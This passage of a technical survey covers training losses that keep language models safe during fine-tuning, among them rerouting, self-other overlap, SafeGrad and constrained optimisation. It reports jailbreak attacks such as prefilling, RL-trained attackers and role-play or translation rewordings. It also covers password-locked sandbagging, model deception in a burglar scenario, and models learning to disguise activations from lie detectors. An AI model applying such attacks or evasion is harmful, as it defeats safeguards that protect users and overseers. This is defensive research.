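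PACT had the best combination of safety and accuracy on both tasks, although its attack success rate on HarmBench, 29.5 per cent, was still four times that of the original model. Constrained SFT gained nothing on GSM8K, which fits the arithmetic above, since a β of 2 nearly freezes the second to fifth tokens. On a third task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, PACT scored 92.8 per cent and plain SFT 95.9. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, PACT reduced the HarmBench rate to zero, below the original model's 9.5 per cent, and matched plain SFT's accuracy.

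An ablation on AG News suggests that most of the gain on HarmBench came from correcting the reference model's predictions after harmful text, rather than from selecting a few tokens. A KL penalty over the whole vocabulary gave a HarmBench rate of 73.0 per cent. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced the rate to 69.0 per cent, and weighting those tokens reduced it to 51.5 per cent. Adding the reference's predictions without the prompt, which makes the correction, then reduced it to 10.5 per cent. A developer could try the same correction with a uniform penalty.

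When the AG News data contained no harmful examples, the HarmBench rate was 8.0 per cent after plain SFT, close to the original model's 7.0. PACT lowered the rate to 6.0 per cent, but accuracy was 88.6 per cent instead of 90.9.

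## Auxiliary losses on internal activations

PACT and the other drift penalties constrain only a model's next-token probabilities, and only on the text where a developer computes the penalties. Two models can give the same answers on that text from different internal states and then behave differently on other prompts. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's activations at the last token of a request reflected whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the user's turn reflected whether the model would refuse. A model can therefore refuse two requests in the same words when its activations represent only one of them as harmful, and it can comply with a request that its activations represent as harmful.

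Activations are the vectors a model computes for each token at each layer. A loss on activations usually compares two of these vectors by squared distance or cosine similarity. Its gradient reaches only the layers up to the point of comparison, so later layers can learn to undo its effect if doing so lowers another part of the loss.

### Staying close to the original activations

The simplest design penalises any movement away from the original model's activations. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, call it LDIFS, for ℓ2 distance in feature space:

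L = L_CE + λ · (1/N) Σ ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀(x)‖²

Here Φ(x) joins the activations from several layers into one vector for training example x, Φ₀(x) is the same vector from the reference model, and N is the number of examples. An older penalty, L2SP, measures the squared distance between the two models' weights instead. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that this distance is a poor measure of how differently the models compute, because two very different sets of weights can compute nearly the same thing.

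They tested LDIFS on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. To measure forgetting, they trained a linear classifier on the model's features for other image datasets, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on satellite photographs with cross-entropy alone lowered average accuracy on the other datasets by 3.8 points. With L2SP it fell by 0.9 points, and with LDIFS it rose by 1.3. Accuracy on the satellite photographs was 98.9 per cent with cross-entropy alone and 98.2 with either penalty. LDIFS compared activations only on the training images, but activations on other datasets also stayed close to the originals.

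Kaczér and colleagues adapted LDIFS to language models by comparing the residual stream (the running vector to which each layer adds its output) at every fifth layer and every token. With this penalty, Qwen2.5-7B learned their swapped-symbol algebra and Faroese tasks about as well as with plain SFT, but the penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment.

One likely reason is that squared distance weights all directions equally. Suppose an activation starts at (10, 0), and its second number tracks a tendency to give harmful advice. A move to (10, 1) adds the same penalty as a harmless move to (11, 0). Chopra's measurements of Gemma 3 1B are consistent with this explanation, since the features inside the activations changed far more than the activations themselves. A larger coefficient might limit such changes, but it would also limit harmless ones.

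### Representation rerouting

Instead of holding all activations in place, a loss can move the ones that accompany harmful text. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, do this with representation rerouting. Let h(x) be the trained model's activation on text x and h₀(x) the original model's. The method uses two losses:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h(x), h₀(x))) on harmful text

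L_retain = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ on text whose processing should not change

The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activation is at right angles to the old one. For example, an original activation of (3, 4) could become (4, −3). Later layers then receive a vector they cannot use to continue the harmful answer, and the model typically breaks off or produces nonsense. The total loss at step t of T is

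L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_reroute + α(t/2T) · L_retain

Rerouting therefore has all the weight at the start, three quarters of it halfway through, and half at the end. The loss has no cross-entropy term, so a developer who wants to teach a task at the same time must add one.

The gradient of the cosine with respect to h has length sin θ/‖h‖, where θ is the angle between the two activations. It is zero at the start, when the activations are identical, so training needs a small disturbance, such as a rounding error, to get moving. The gradient then grows until the angle reaches 90 degrees, where the maximum in the formula sets it to zero. Because the gradient is always perpendicular to h, a gradient step of any size also makes h longer. This may be why Zou and colleagues saw activations grow sharply on harmful text, although the loss does not reward larger activations.

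The choice of training text matters as much as the loss formula. A model that already refuses harmful requests seldom enters the internal states that rerouting is meant to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from some of their examples and kept only the harmful answers. The text used to preserve the model's normal activations included ordinary conversations, harmless questions that look dangerous and, for Llama, refusals. Leaving out the refusals made the model more robust but less capable.

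They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained Mistral-7B-Instruct similarly. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench (%), the share of harmless requests refused (%), and MT-Bench scores.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Mistral with rerouting | Llama-3 8B | Llama with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests as written | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Attacker supplies the answer's opening | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
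| Average of ten harmful-request tests | 76.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

The second row shows the method's main advantage, which is that rerouting acts on harmful answers already under way, where ordinary refusal training is weak. The benchmark scores hardly changed, but they don't measure refusals of harmless requests, which nearly tripled for Llama.

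Part of the benefit is available without changing the model. Zou and colleagues used the same data to train a small classifier on Llama's activations, and stopped any answer it classified as harmful. With the threshold set to give the same rate of unnecessary refusals, the average attack success rate over five tests was 6.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 for rerouting and 32.6 for the original model. But the attackers did not know about the classifier, and an attack aimed at it would probably succeed more often.

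### Rerouting under stronger attacks

Most of those attacks were not designed to defeat rerouting. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model. They also tested a defence that acts only on outputs. For each harmful response, it adds max(0, m − CE)² to the loss, where CE is the response's cross-entropy. This makes the response less likely until CE reaches a threshold m. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The last column comes from a judge instructed to count only answers of practical use to an attacker.

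| Model and defence | Mean of four judges | StrongREJECT judge | Usable harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B, none | 84.9 | 76.8 | 66.3 |
| Llama-3 8B, output threshold | 78.6 | 69.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3 8B, rerouting | 47.4 | 24.7 | 12.7 |
| Qwen-3 8B, none | 77.3 | 64.3 | 60.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B, output threshold | 74.0 | 62.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen-3 8B, rerouting | 72.8 | 49.2 | 44.4 |

Rerouting still protected Llama much better than the output threshold did, which is good evidence for acting on activations. The advantage was far smaller on Qwen. The mean attack success rate across four judges understates rerouting's protection, because one judge, WildGuard, counted at least 97 per cent of attacks on the rerouted models as successes. Without WildGuard, the mean is about 30 per cent for Llama and 65 per cent for Qwen. Even the lower figure is far above the 3.8 per cent in the original tests,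 although the judges and requests also differed.

Simko and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy the rerouting loss by shifting or disguising its activations while the harmful text stays almost as likely as before. They therefore add the output threshold to rerouting, and a KL penalty to limit over-refusal. They also train the model to prefer "honeypots", answers that look harmful but are useless, over answers that would really help an attacker. This reduced the mean attack success rate on Qwen from 72.8 to 55.1 per cent but raised it on Llama from 47.4 to 54.6 per cent. They had chosen the settings using a different kind of attack, and the settings for Llama did not transfer.

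Over-refusal has also been a weakness of rerouting in comparisons with newer methods. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about a request before answering. The model balanced resisting attacks and answering harmless questions better than 8-billion-parameter models with circuit breakers did.

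Rerouting also leaves the underlying ability in the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested it on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Before rerouting, a fixed change to the activations recovered 99 per cent of the hidden performance. After rerouting, the same change recovered none, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19 per cent. But the rerouted models were still almost as accurate as the original when given the password, and removing the added weights undid the protection. Rerouting is therefore not a substitute for deleting the ability when a developer releases the weights.

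### Self-other overlap

A loss can also compare two prompts within the same model. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, start from research linking empathy to similar brain activity when people think about themselves and about others. They reason that a model which represents itself and others alike will find it harder to deceive. Their loss is

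L = (1/n) ‖a(self) − a(other)‖²

where a is the output of the attention block at one chosen layer and n is the number of values compared. In the "self" prompt, the model wants to steal an object and must suggest a room to itself. In the "other" prompt, a burglar called Bob wants the object and the model must suggest a room to Bob. Neither prompt mentions which rooms exist or what is in them.

In the test scenario, the model and Bob both want to steal a valuable object that is in one of two rooms. The model is told which room, and Bob asks it where the object is. Sending Bob to the wrong room counts as deception. The table gives the deception rate in per cent, averaged over five training runs, and MT-Bench scores.

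| Model | Deception before | Deception after | MT-Bench before | MT-Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 17.3 | 7.26 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 9.4 | 8.81 | 8.4 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 2.7 | 8.96 | 8.5 |

Prompting the models to be honest had almost no effect. The trained models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 per cent of the time. In a new scenario about a treasure hunt, the deception rate fell from about 100 per cent to zero in the two larger models, but was still 99.7 per cent in Mistral.

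The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the result was unsurprising. He argued that a model has an obvious answer when asked where it should go, so making it treat Bob's question the same way would produce that answer. Vaiana replied that the training prompts have no obvious answer and that the loss is symmetric. If the two activations are (2, 0) and (0, 2), for example, the loss pulls both towards (1, 1). Vaiana had expected a mixture of honest and deceptive answers, but honest answers predominated in every model.

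That is a fair reply to the claim that the training just copied one answer onto the other. It doesn't explain why training favoured the honest answer, and Vaiana concedes that the team had not compared the method with plain SFT on honest answers or shown that it generalises robustly. Without the SFT comparison, it is unclear whether the activation loss adds anything. Another useful control would be to bring together activations on pairs of prompts unrelated to self and other. Misdirecting a burglar is also very different from the deception that worries developers, such as telling users what they want to hear.

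### Aligning a guardrail's reasoning with its verdict

Activation losses can also supplement ordinary SFT on a structured task. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained ARBITER, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks whether a user's prompt is safe. The model writes a short argument that the prompt is safe, another that it is unsafe, and a deliberation comparing the two. It then states which argument won and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the offending phrases.

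The reasoning takes up to 88 tokens and the verdict only one or two, so cross-entropy averaged over all tokens mostly trains the reasoning. Islam and colleagues average the loss within each part of the output first, and then add the parts:

L = 0.1 L_reasoning + 0.5 L_winner + L_verdict + L_explanation + 0.1 L_syntax + 0.2 L_align

With 88 reasoning tokens and a one-token verdict, the verdict token has 880 times the weight of each reasoning token.

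The alignment term L_align is the only part computed on activations. It pools the last layer's activations over each passage into one vector and takes the cosine similarity of the deliberation with the safe case, s(safe), and with the unsafe case, s(unsafe). If the correct verdict is y, the main part of the term is

−log [exp(s(y)) / (exp(s(safe)) + exp(s(unsafe)))]

This pulls the deliberation towards the case that matches the correct verdict. For unsafe prompts, the loss has a second term, 1 minus the cosine similarity between the deliberation and the explanation, which makes the two more similar.

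Islam and colleagues trained a separate model on each of three datasets and tested each model on all three. The table shows averages of their F1 scores for detecting unsafe prompts. F1 is measured out of 100, and both missed unsafe prompts and false alarms lower it.

| Training | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary cross-entropy | 84.4 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning, ordinary cross-entropy | 77.6 | 71.3 |
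| Reasoning, separate losses without alignment | 86.7 | 75.3 |
| Reasoning, separate losses with alignment | 86.0 | 76.8 |

Averaging each part separately accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary cross-entropy with reasoning. The alignment term raised scores by 1.5 points on unfamiliar datasets and lowered them by 0.6 on familiar ones. These differences are not much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points. The full method takes ten times as long per prompt as a model that does not reason. It wrongly flags only 4.8 per cent of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest.

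Similar activations also did not guarantee consistent reasoning. Two people read 200 of the trained model's outputs and found that the deliberation matched the final verdict in only about 85 per cent of them. The named winner, which the model learned through ordinary cross-entropy, matched the verdict in 99.5 per cent.

### Preventive steering

Preventive steering changes activations during training without adding a loss. It uses a persona vector, a direction in activation space associated with a character trait. To find one for "evil", Kaczér and colleagues had the model answer the same questions under an evil system prompt and a helpful one, kept the answers that matched their prompts, and subtracted the average activations:

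v = mean h(evil answers) − mean h(helpful answers)

During fine-tuning, they added this vector to the activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The loss is still cross-entropy on the example responses, and the developer removes the vector after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that adding the evil vector during training helps prevent evil because the model no longer has to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training examples are easiest to fit when an activation has a value of 5 along v, and the model starts at 0. Plain SFT moves the model to 5. If the added vector supplies the 5, the model can stay at 0, including after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 8, training pushes the model to −3.

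Preventive steering greatly reduced emergent misalignment in Kaczér and colleagues' supervised experiments, with little or no loss on harmless tasks, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics without steering raised its accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With the evil vector, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent at strength 1 and fell to 38 per cent at strength 5, probably because in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own solutions while the vector disrupts its activations.

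### Whether activations track the intended behaviour

Each of these methods assumes that a direction or distance in activation space represents a behaviour, and the experiments only partly support this. In Gemma, self-other overlap training cut deception by 91 points without changing the average distance between "self" and "other" activations in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Carauleanu and colleagues then looked at the attention layers, where the distance did fall. Vaiana also reports building toy cases in which the overlap loss was close to zero but the model could still distinguish itself from others.

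A direction found by comparing two groups of activations reflects everything that differs between the groups. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell honest from dishonest activations in five models. Before the models were fine-tuned on wrong answers, the best AUC scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, and fine-tuning raised them by 0.16 to 0.28. AUC is the chance that a classifier correctly ranks a random pair of one honest and one dishonest activation, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifiers may have learned to detect honesty, or only the traces that fine-tuning leaves. If they detect only the traces, a loss built on such a direction could remove those without reducing the dishonesty.

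An accurate direction can become inaccurate once a model trains against it. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, studied a related problem by using a lie detector to help label preference data. It found that training made models more honest when the detector caught most lies, but deceptive when it missed many. The follow-up, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, uses the detector only to label the data, before training begins. No gradient passes through the detector, so the model is less likely to learn to disguise the activations the detector reads.

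## Weighting the added term and detecting failure

Every auxiliary loss needs a coefficient. A published value is only a rough guide because the coefficient's effect depends on how the code sums and averages the loss terms, so a developer has to put the terms on the same scale before tuning anything.

### Sums and averages

The effect of a given coefficient depends on whether the code sums or averages the supervised loss over tokens. For a 200-token response with an average loss of 1 per token, a coefficient of 0.03 gives a supervised term of 6 if the code sums and 0.03 if it averages. DPO loss starts at 0.693, so the summed term is nearly nine times the initial DPO loss, while the averaged term is about a twenty-third of it.

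DPO's constant, β, has the same problem. Standard DPO uses total log-probabilities, and Yuan and colleagues tried β values of 0.01 and 0.1 for losses of this kind. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, divides each response's log-ratio by its length and uses a β of 5. When both responses have 200 tokens, this is equivalent to a β of 0.025 in standard DPO. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts in the other direction by multiplying β by the median response length. This conversion is exact only when both responses have that length. Training can fail if β isn't converted. SimPO averages over tokens, and according to *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), its performance collapsed with DPO's usual β of 0.1 and three epochs of training. The researchers went back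 to a β of 2.5 and one epoch.

Two terms in the same loss can also scale differently with response length. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.objectives.llm.sft* averages cross-entropy over each response's tokens by default, but developers can switch this off. It averages the KL penalty over tokens either way. With 200-token responses, switching off the averaging makes cross-entropy 200 times as large and leaves the penalty unchanged, so the KL coefficient has to rise 200-fold to keep the same balance.

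The table shows how much the units vary between studies.

| Study | Value | What it multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.03 | Cross-entropy, apparently averaged over tokens, beside DPO with a β of 0.01 |
| Pang and colleagues | 1 | Cross-entropy averaged over tokens, beside DPO with a β of 0.1 |
| Hong and colleagues (ORPO) | 0.1 | The preference term; cross-entropy has a weight of 1 |
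| Zhu, Su and colleagues (anchored SFT) | 0.05 | KL over the whole vocabulary, beside probability-weighted cross-entropy |
| *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (PACT) | 3 | KL over 50 safety tokens, beside cross-entropy |
| *Olmo 3* | 5 | The gap between two log-ratios, each averaged over tokens |

How the code averages the loss across a batch also matters, particularly when a developer mixes short refusals with long task responses. In a batch with a 20-token refusal and a 400-token solution, the refusal gets less than 5 per cent of the weight if the code averages over all 420 tokens, but half if it averages within each response first. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that one line of code determines which method is used, and that many developers don't know they are making this choice.

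To save memory, training code often splits a large batch into parts and adds up their gradients, which is called gradient accumulation. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that three open-source libraries (OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl) averaged the loss within each part and then averaged the parts, which makes a token's weight depend on the length of the other responses in its part. *Tulu 3* (2024) avoided this problem by summing the loss over tokens, with a learning rate chosen for the sum.

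Fixing the averaging in OpenRLHF raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 48.3 to 49.1. Fixing a second bug alone, in the DeepSpeed library that OpenRLHF relies on, raised it to 53.4. In some configurations, DeepSpeed passed only the gradients from the first part of each batch to the optimiser. Several published methods had looked better than SFT partly because their SFT baselines had these bugs. Anyone testing a new loss should run the baseline in the same code.

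### Comparing gradients

A loss affects training through its gradient, so two losses with equal values can have unequal influence, and adding 100 to a loss changes no update. In the summed example, cross-entropy contributes 6 to the total and DPO only 0.693. But the gradient with respect to the chosen response's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.03 for cross-entropy and 0.05 for DPO with a β of 0.1, so DPO raises that log-probability more strongly.

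At the largest weight that Yuan and colleagues tried, the cross-entropy and DPO losses started out about equal. But if the researchers averaged cross-entropy over tokens, it pushed up the probability of a 200-token response only half as strongly as DPO did.

The gradients with respect to the model's weights are a better guide. Let g be the gradient of the main loss and h that of the added term, before its coefficient. A small step with learning rate η changes the main loss by approximately

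−η(‖g‖² + λ g · h)

and three numbers describe the balance: the norm ‖g‖, the weighted norm λ‖h‖, and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. To get them, a developer runs the backward pass separately for each term on the same few dozen batches and averages the results. If the cosine is negative, the added term slows progress on the main loss. If λ‖h‖ times the size of that negative cosine exceeds ‖g‖, the main loss rises.

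Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, used gradient norms to set the coefficient itself. They fine-tuned the text encoder of an image generator with a main loss and an auxiliary one, and chose

λ = ‖g‖ / ‖h‖

averaged over the first training batches, so that the two gradients started at equal length. They then kept λ fixed. An auxiliary gradient shrinks as the model satisfies the term, so recalculating the ratio during training would keep raising the coefficient until the auxiliary loss dominated.

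Drift penalties have zero gradient at the start of training, so the ratio used to match gradient norms is undefined. A developer has to measure it after a short stretch of plain SFT. If the added term is meant only as a mild correction, equal norms give it a lot of influence, so it is sensible to try a smaller weight first.

Very large gradients can stop training. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) describes a preference loss whose gradient norms grew so large at several settings that training ended in invalid numbers. A version rescaled to match DPO's gradients trained normally at the same settings. Clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, prevents some of these failures, but when the added term causes the excess, clipping also shrinks the main loss's contribution.

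### Changing the coefficient during training

A decaying weight suits an auxiliary term that is useful mainly at the start of training. In *Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a model extra output layers that predict tokens further ahead, and added the cross-entropy of those layers to the usual loss. Distant tokens are harder to predict, so the auxiliary losses were larger, and models tended to reduce them at the expense of next-token prediction. To counter this, they multiplied the auxiliary losses by 0.01 and by a factor that decays over training. The extra layers therefore affect training most at the beginning, and the run ends close to ordinary SFT.

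The same schedule would be risky for a safety penalty if the new data keep pulling the model away from refusing, because the penalty would be weakest at the end of training, just before the developer releases the model.

### Projecting out a conflict

Another approach changes the task gradient only when it would make safety worse. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute a task gradient g on the user's examples and a safety gradient h on a small set of harmful prompts, where the safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model. If g · h is negative, they replace g with

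g′ = g − (g · h / ‖h‖²) h

which removes the part of g that opposes h. The final gradient is g′ + ρh, where ρ is the usual coefficient.

Suppose g is (3, −1) and h is (0, 0.5). Adding them gives (3, −0.5), and a step against that gradient increases the safety loss. The projection turns g into (3, 0), so with ρ = 1 the final gradient is (3, 0.5), and a small step against it reduces both losses.

Yi and colleagues measured only mild conflicts between the task and safety gradients. The cosine between them was 0.02 when the user's data were harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of them were harmful and −0.16 when all of them were. At −0.16, a plain weighted sum makes safety worse only if the task gradient is more than six times as large as the weighted safety gradient. That can easily happen early in training, while the model is still close to the original and the KL gradient is tiny.

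In the SafeGrad experiments, Gemma-3-4B was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with between 5 and 25 per cent harmful examples in the data. On average, the model gave unsafe responses to 49.4 per cent of harmful prompts after plain SFT and 4.0 per cent with SafeGrad, while accuracy was 94.3 per cent after plain SFT and 93.7 per cent with SafeGrad. Raising the coefficient ρ from 0.5 to 100 had little effect, reducing unsafe responses from 4.4 to 3.4 per cent and accuracy from 93.9 to 92.8 per cent.

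It is less clear that the projection is responsible for the result. With only ten safety examples, replacing the KL loss with cross-entropy on refusals raised unsafe responses from 4.6 to 31.5 per cent, so the choice of safety loss mattered a lot. All the ablations kept the projection, so a weighted sum with the same KL loss might have done nearly as well.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports conflicts between the two gradients in a large fraction of its training steps and picks at random which one to correct. This avoids always favouring safety, but it corrects the safety gradient in about half the conflicts.

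### Safety as a constraint

Developers usually care more about how much safety the model is allowed to lose than about the ideal weight for safety. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, put this limit into the training problem and calculate the weight from it. For each example in a safety dataset, they measure d, the rise in the safe response's cross-entropy since training began. They aim to keep d above 0.1 for no more than 5 per cent of the examples.

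Counting examples gives no usable gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp and require

c = average of max(1 + 10(d − 0.1), 0) − 0.05 ≤ 0

At each step the coefficient on the constraint's gradient ∇c is

λ = max(0, (κc − g · ∇c) / ‖∇c‖²)

If an ordinary step would stay within the limit, λ is zero and the update is plain SFT. When the model is exactly at the limit (c = 0), the formula gives the same projection as SafeGrad, and λ is 2 for the vectors in the earlier example. When the model is over the limit, λ is larger, which moves the model back toward the limit. κ is set to 1 divided by the learning rate, which is meant to correct any violation in a single step.

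With these settings the ramp simplifies to max(10d, 0), so the constraint limits the average rise to 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is far stricter than the described limit, which allows 5 per cent of examples to rise by more than 0.1. The constraint also gives every worsened example the same weight in the gradient, although the paper presents the method as emphasising the worst cases.

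The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B when half the training examples were harmful. The unsafe responses column shows the percentage of responses that a classifier flagged as unsafe, and SST-2 is a sentiment task.

| Training | SST-2: unsafe | SST-2: accuracy | GSM8K: unsafe | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model before the task | 35.0 | 94.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| SFT | 54.6 | 97.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
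| SafeGrad | 44.5 | 96.7 | 49.5 | 54.2 |
| Constraint | 34.0 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

The constraint kept unsafe responses at about their starting level, but on GSM8K the model gained only 10 points, compared with 46 from SFT. SafeGrad prevented about half of the damage on both tasks, much less than in its original tests, which used less harmful data and a different classifier. The constraint roughly doubles the time per step. A variant that uses less compute by adjusting λ gradually was about as accurate, but less safe on two of the three tasks. The guarantee of staying within the limit also requires exact gradients, but the experiments used estimates from ten safety examples at a time.

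A single coefficient, even an adaptive one, applies equally to easy and difficult prompts. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead give each training example its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that example's constraint and falls once the model satisfies it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model, while requiring a high probability of refusal on every unsafe prompt and a low probability on every safe prompt.

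The average violation among the worst 5 per cent of cases was 0.32 with a fixed penalty, 0.31 with a constraint on the average and 0.09 with separate multipliers. The model trained with separate multipliers refused every unsafe test prompt. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 5 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the alternatives at the same refusal rate. In a separate experiment on ranking search results, raising a fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged.

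Multipliers that are adjusted in response to constraint violations can overshoot, so they also need tuning. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to address this instability in reinforcement learning.

### What to log

The total loss can fall while one of its terms gets worse, so a developer needs separate records of the following:

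- Each term before its coefficient, on training and held-out data, along with the coefficient if it varies. The gradient norms and cosine are worth recomputing a few times per run.
- The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, both in total and per token. A fall in both is a reason to read samples.
- KL divergence from the reference model on task prompts, ordinary prompts and harmful prompts, with a note of its order.
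- Response length, and the share of responses that reach the length limit without ending.
- Refusal rates on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look dangerous, measured on text the model writes.
- Task accuracy, with the same sampling settings throughout.

The first safety test should come within about ten updates, since most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' summarisation run had happened by then. Moderate changes are hard to detect with small test sets, since with 200 prompts and a true compliance rate of 10 per cent, the standard error is about two percentage points.

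Loss and gradient curves can also reveal bugs in the code. In the experiments by Limozin and colleagues, the averaging bug made the loss curve noisier, while the optimiser bug shifted its level and made gradient norms much too low. A simple check is to process the same batch whole and then in eight parts, since the loss and gradient should match. Reported norms need checking too, because *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a now-fixed bug that made the gradient norm in a widely used library grow with the number of parts the batch was split into.

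An added term often brings extra data, which might help even without the term. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, which trained a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves. The model found the best move in 20.6 per cent of positions after training on 100,000 examples, and in 22.6 per cent when they added 200,000 auxiliary examples about the rules of play. Adding 200,000 ordinary examples instead gave almost the same result, 22.2 per cent. For a safety loss, the equivalent control is plain SFT on data that includes the same refusals.

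### Diagnosing a failed run

The remedies in the table are starting points, and changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell which cause was right.

| Symptom | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Added term improves while task accuracy stalls | The added term dominates the gradient | Cut its coefficient tenfold |
| Results match plain SFT | The coefficient is too small for the code's units | Compare gradient norms after a short stretch of training |
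| Chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, and refusals or accuracy fall | Likelihood displacement | Remove pairs with very similar responses, or add a little cross-entropy |
| KL stays near zero and the model does not learn the task | The drift penalty is too strong | Check whether the code sums KL but averages cross-entropy |
| Responses keep getting longer | The preference term uses total log-probabilities | Average over tokens and rescale β |
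| Compliance with harmful requests jumps in the first few updates | Early steps are too large | Warm up the learning rate |
| Average safety loss is steady but some harmful requests now succeed | A few prompts have degraded badly | Inspect the worst prompts and constrain them individually |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | The safety data contain only harmful prompts | Add harmless prompts that look dangerous, with good answers |
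| Text becomes broken or changes language | A penalty is suppressing ordinary words | Lower its coefficient, or penalise fewer tokens |
| Loss becomes an invalid number | Gradients are too large, or the code takes the log of zero | Put a floor inside the log, then lower the coefficient |
| Results change with the number of GPUs | The code averages averages | Divide the summed loss by the total token count |

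## How the objectives compare on capability and safety

Researchers who propose a new loss usually compare it with plain SFT and a few rivals, on data and settings they chose. Two studies from 2026 compared a wider range of methods. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data and measured how much safety they lost. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on subtly harmful data and measured how far the harm spread. The two studies' results for KL penalties look contradictory, but their coefficients differ by a factor of 100.

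### Methods that change only the prompt

Some methods in these studies keep the cross-entropy loss and change the text before each response. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token before the prompt to label the example as safe or unsafe. The model learns to associate each token with the matching behaviour, and the developer adds the safe token to every prompt after deployment. Korbak and colleagues used this approach for pretraining in 2023.

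Inoculation prompting, which two research groups proposed in 2025, is meant for training data that contain unwanted behaviour. During training, each prompt includes an instruction to behave badly, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant". A model that follows the instruction already fits the bad examples fairly well, so training changes its default behaviour less. The developer removes the instruction after training. Preventive steering works on the same principle but adds a vector instead of an instruction.

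### Six objectives on harmless data

Vennemeyer and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting. Their main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained with LoRA at the same learning rate for every method. The data were GSM8K and questions on engineering, law and cybersecurity. Each run stopped after a fixed number of tokens, from 25,000 to 800,000.

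The evaluation measured attack success on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, reworded in five fixed ways. The rewordings told the model to open with a cheerful agreement, pretend to be a character with no rules, play an unrestricted assistant, write a Wikipedia article on the topic, or translate the request into Zulu and then respond. An ordinary user could copy these attacks from the internet, and none adapts to the model being attacked.

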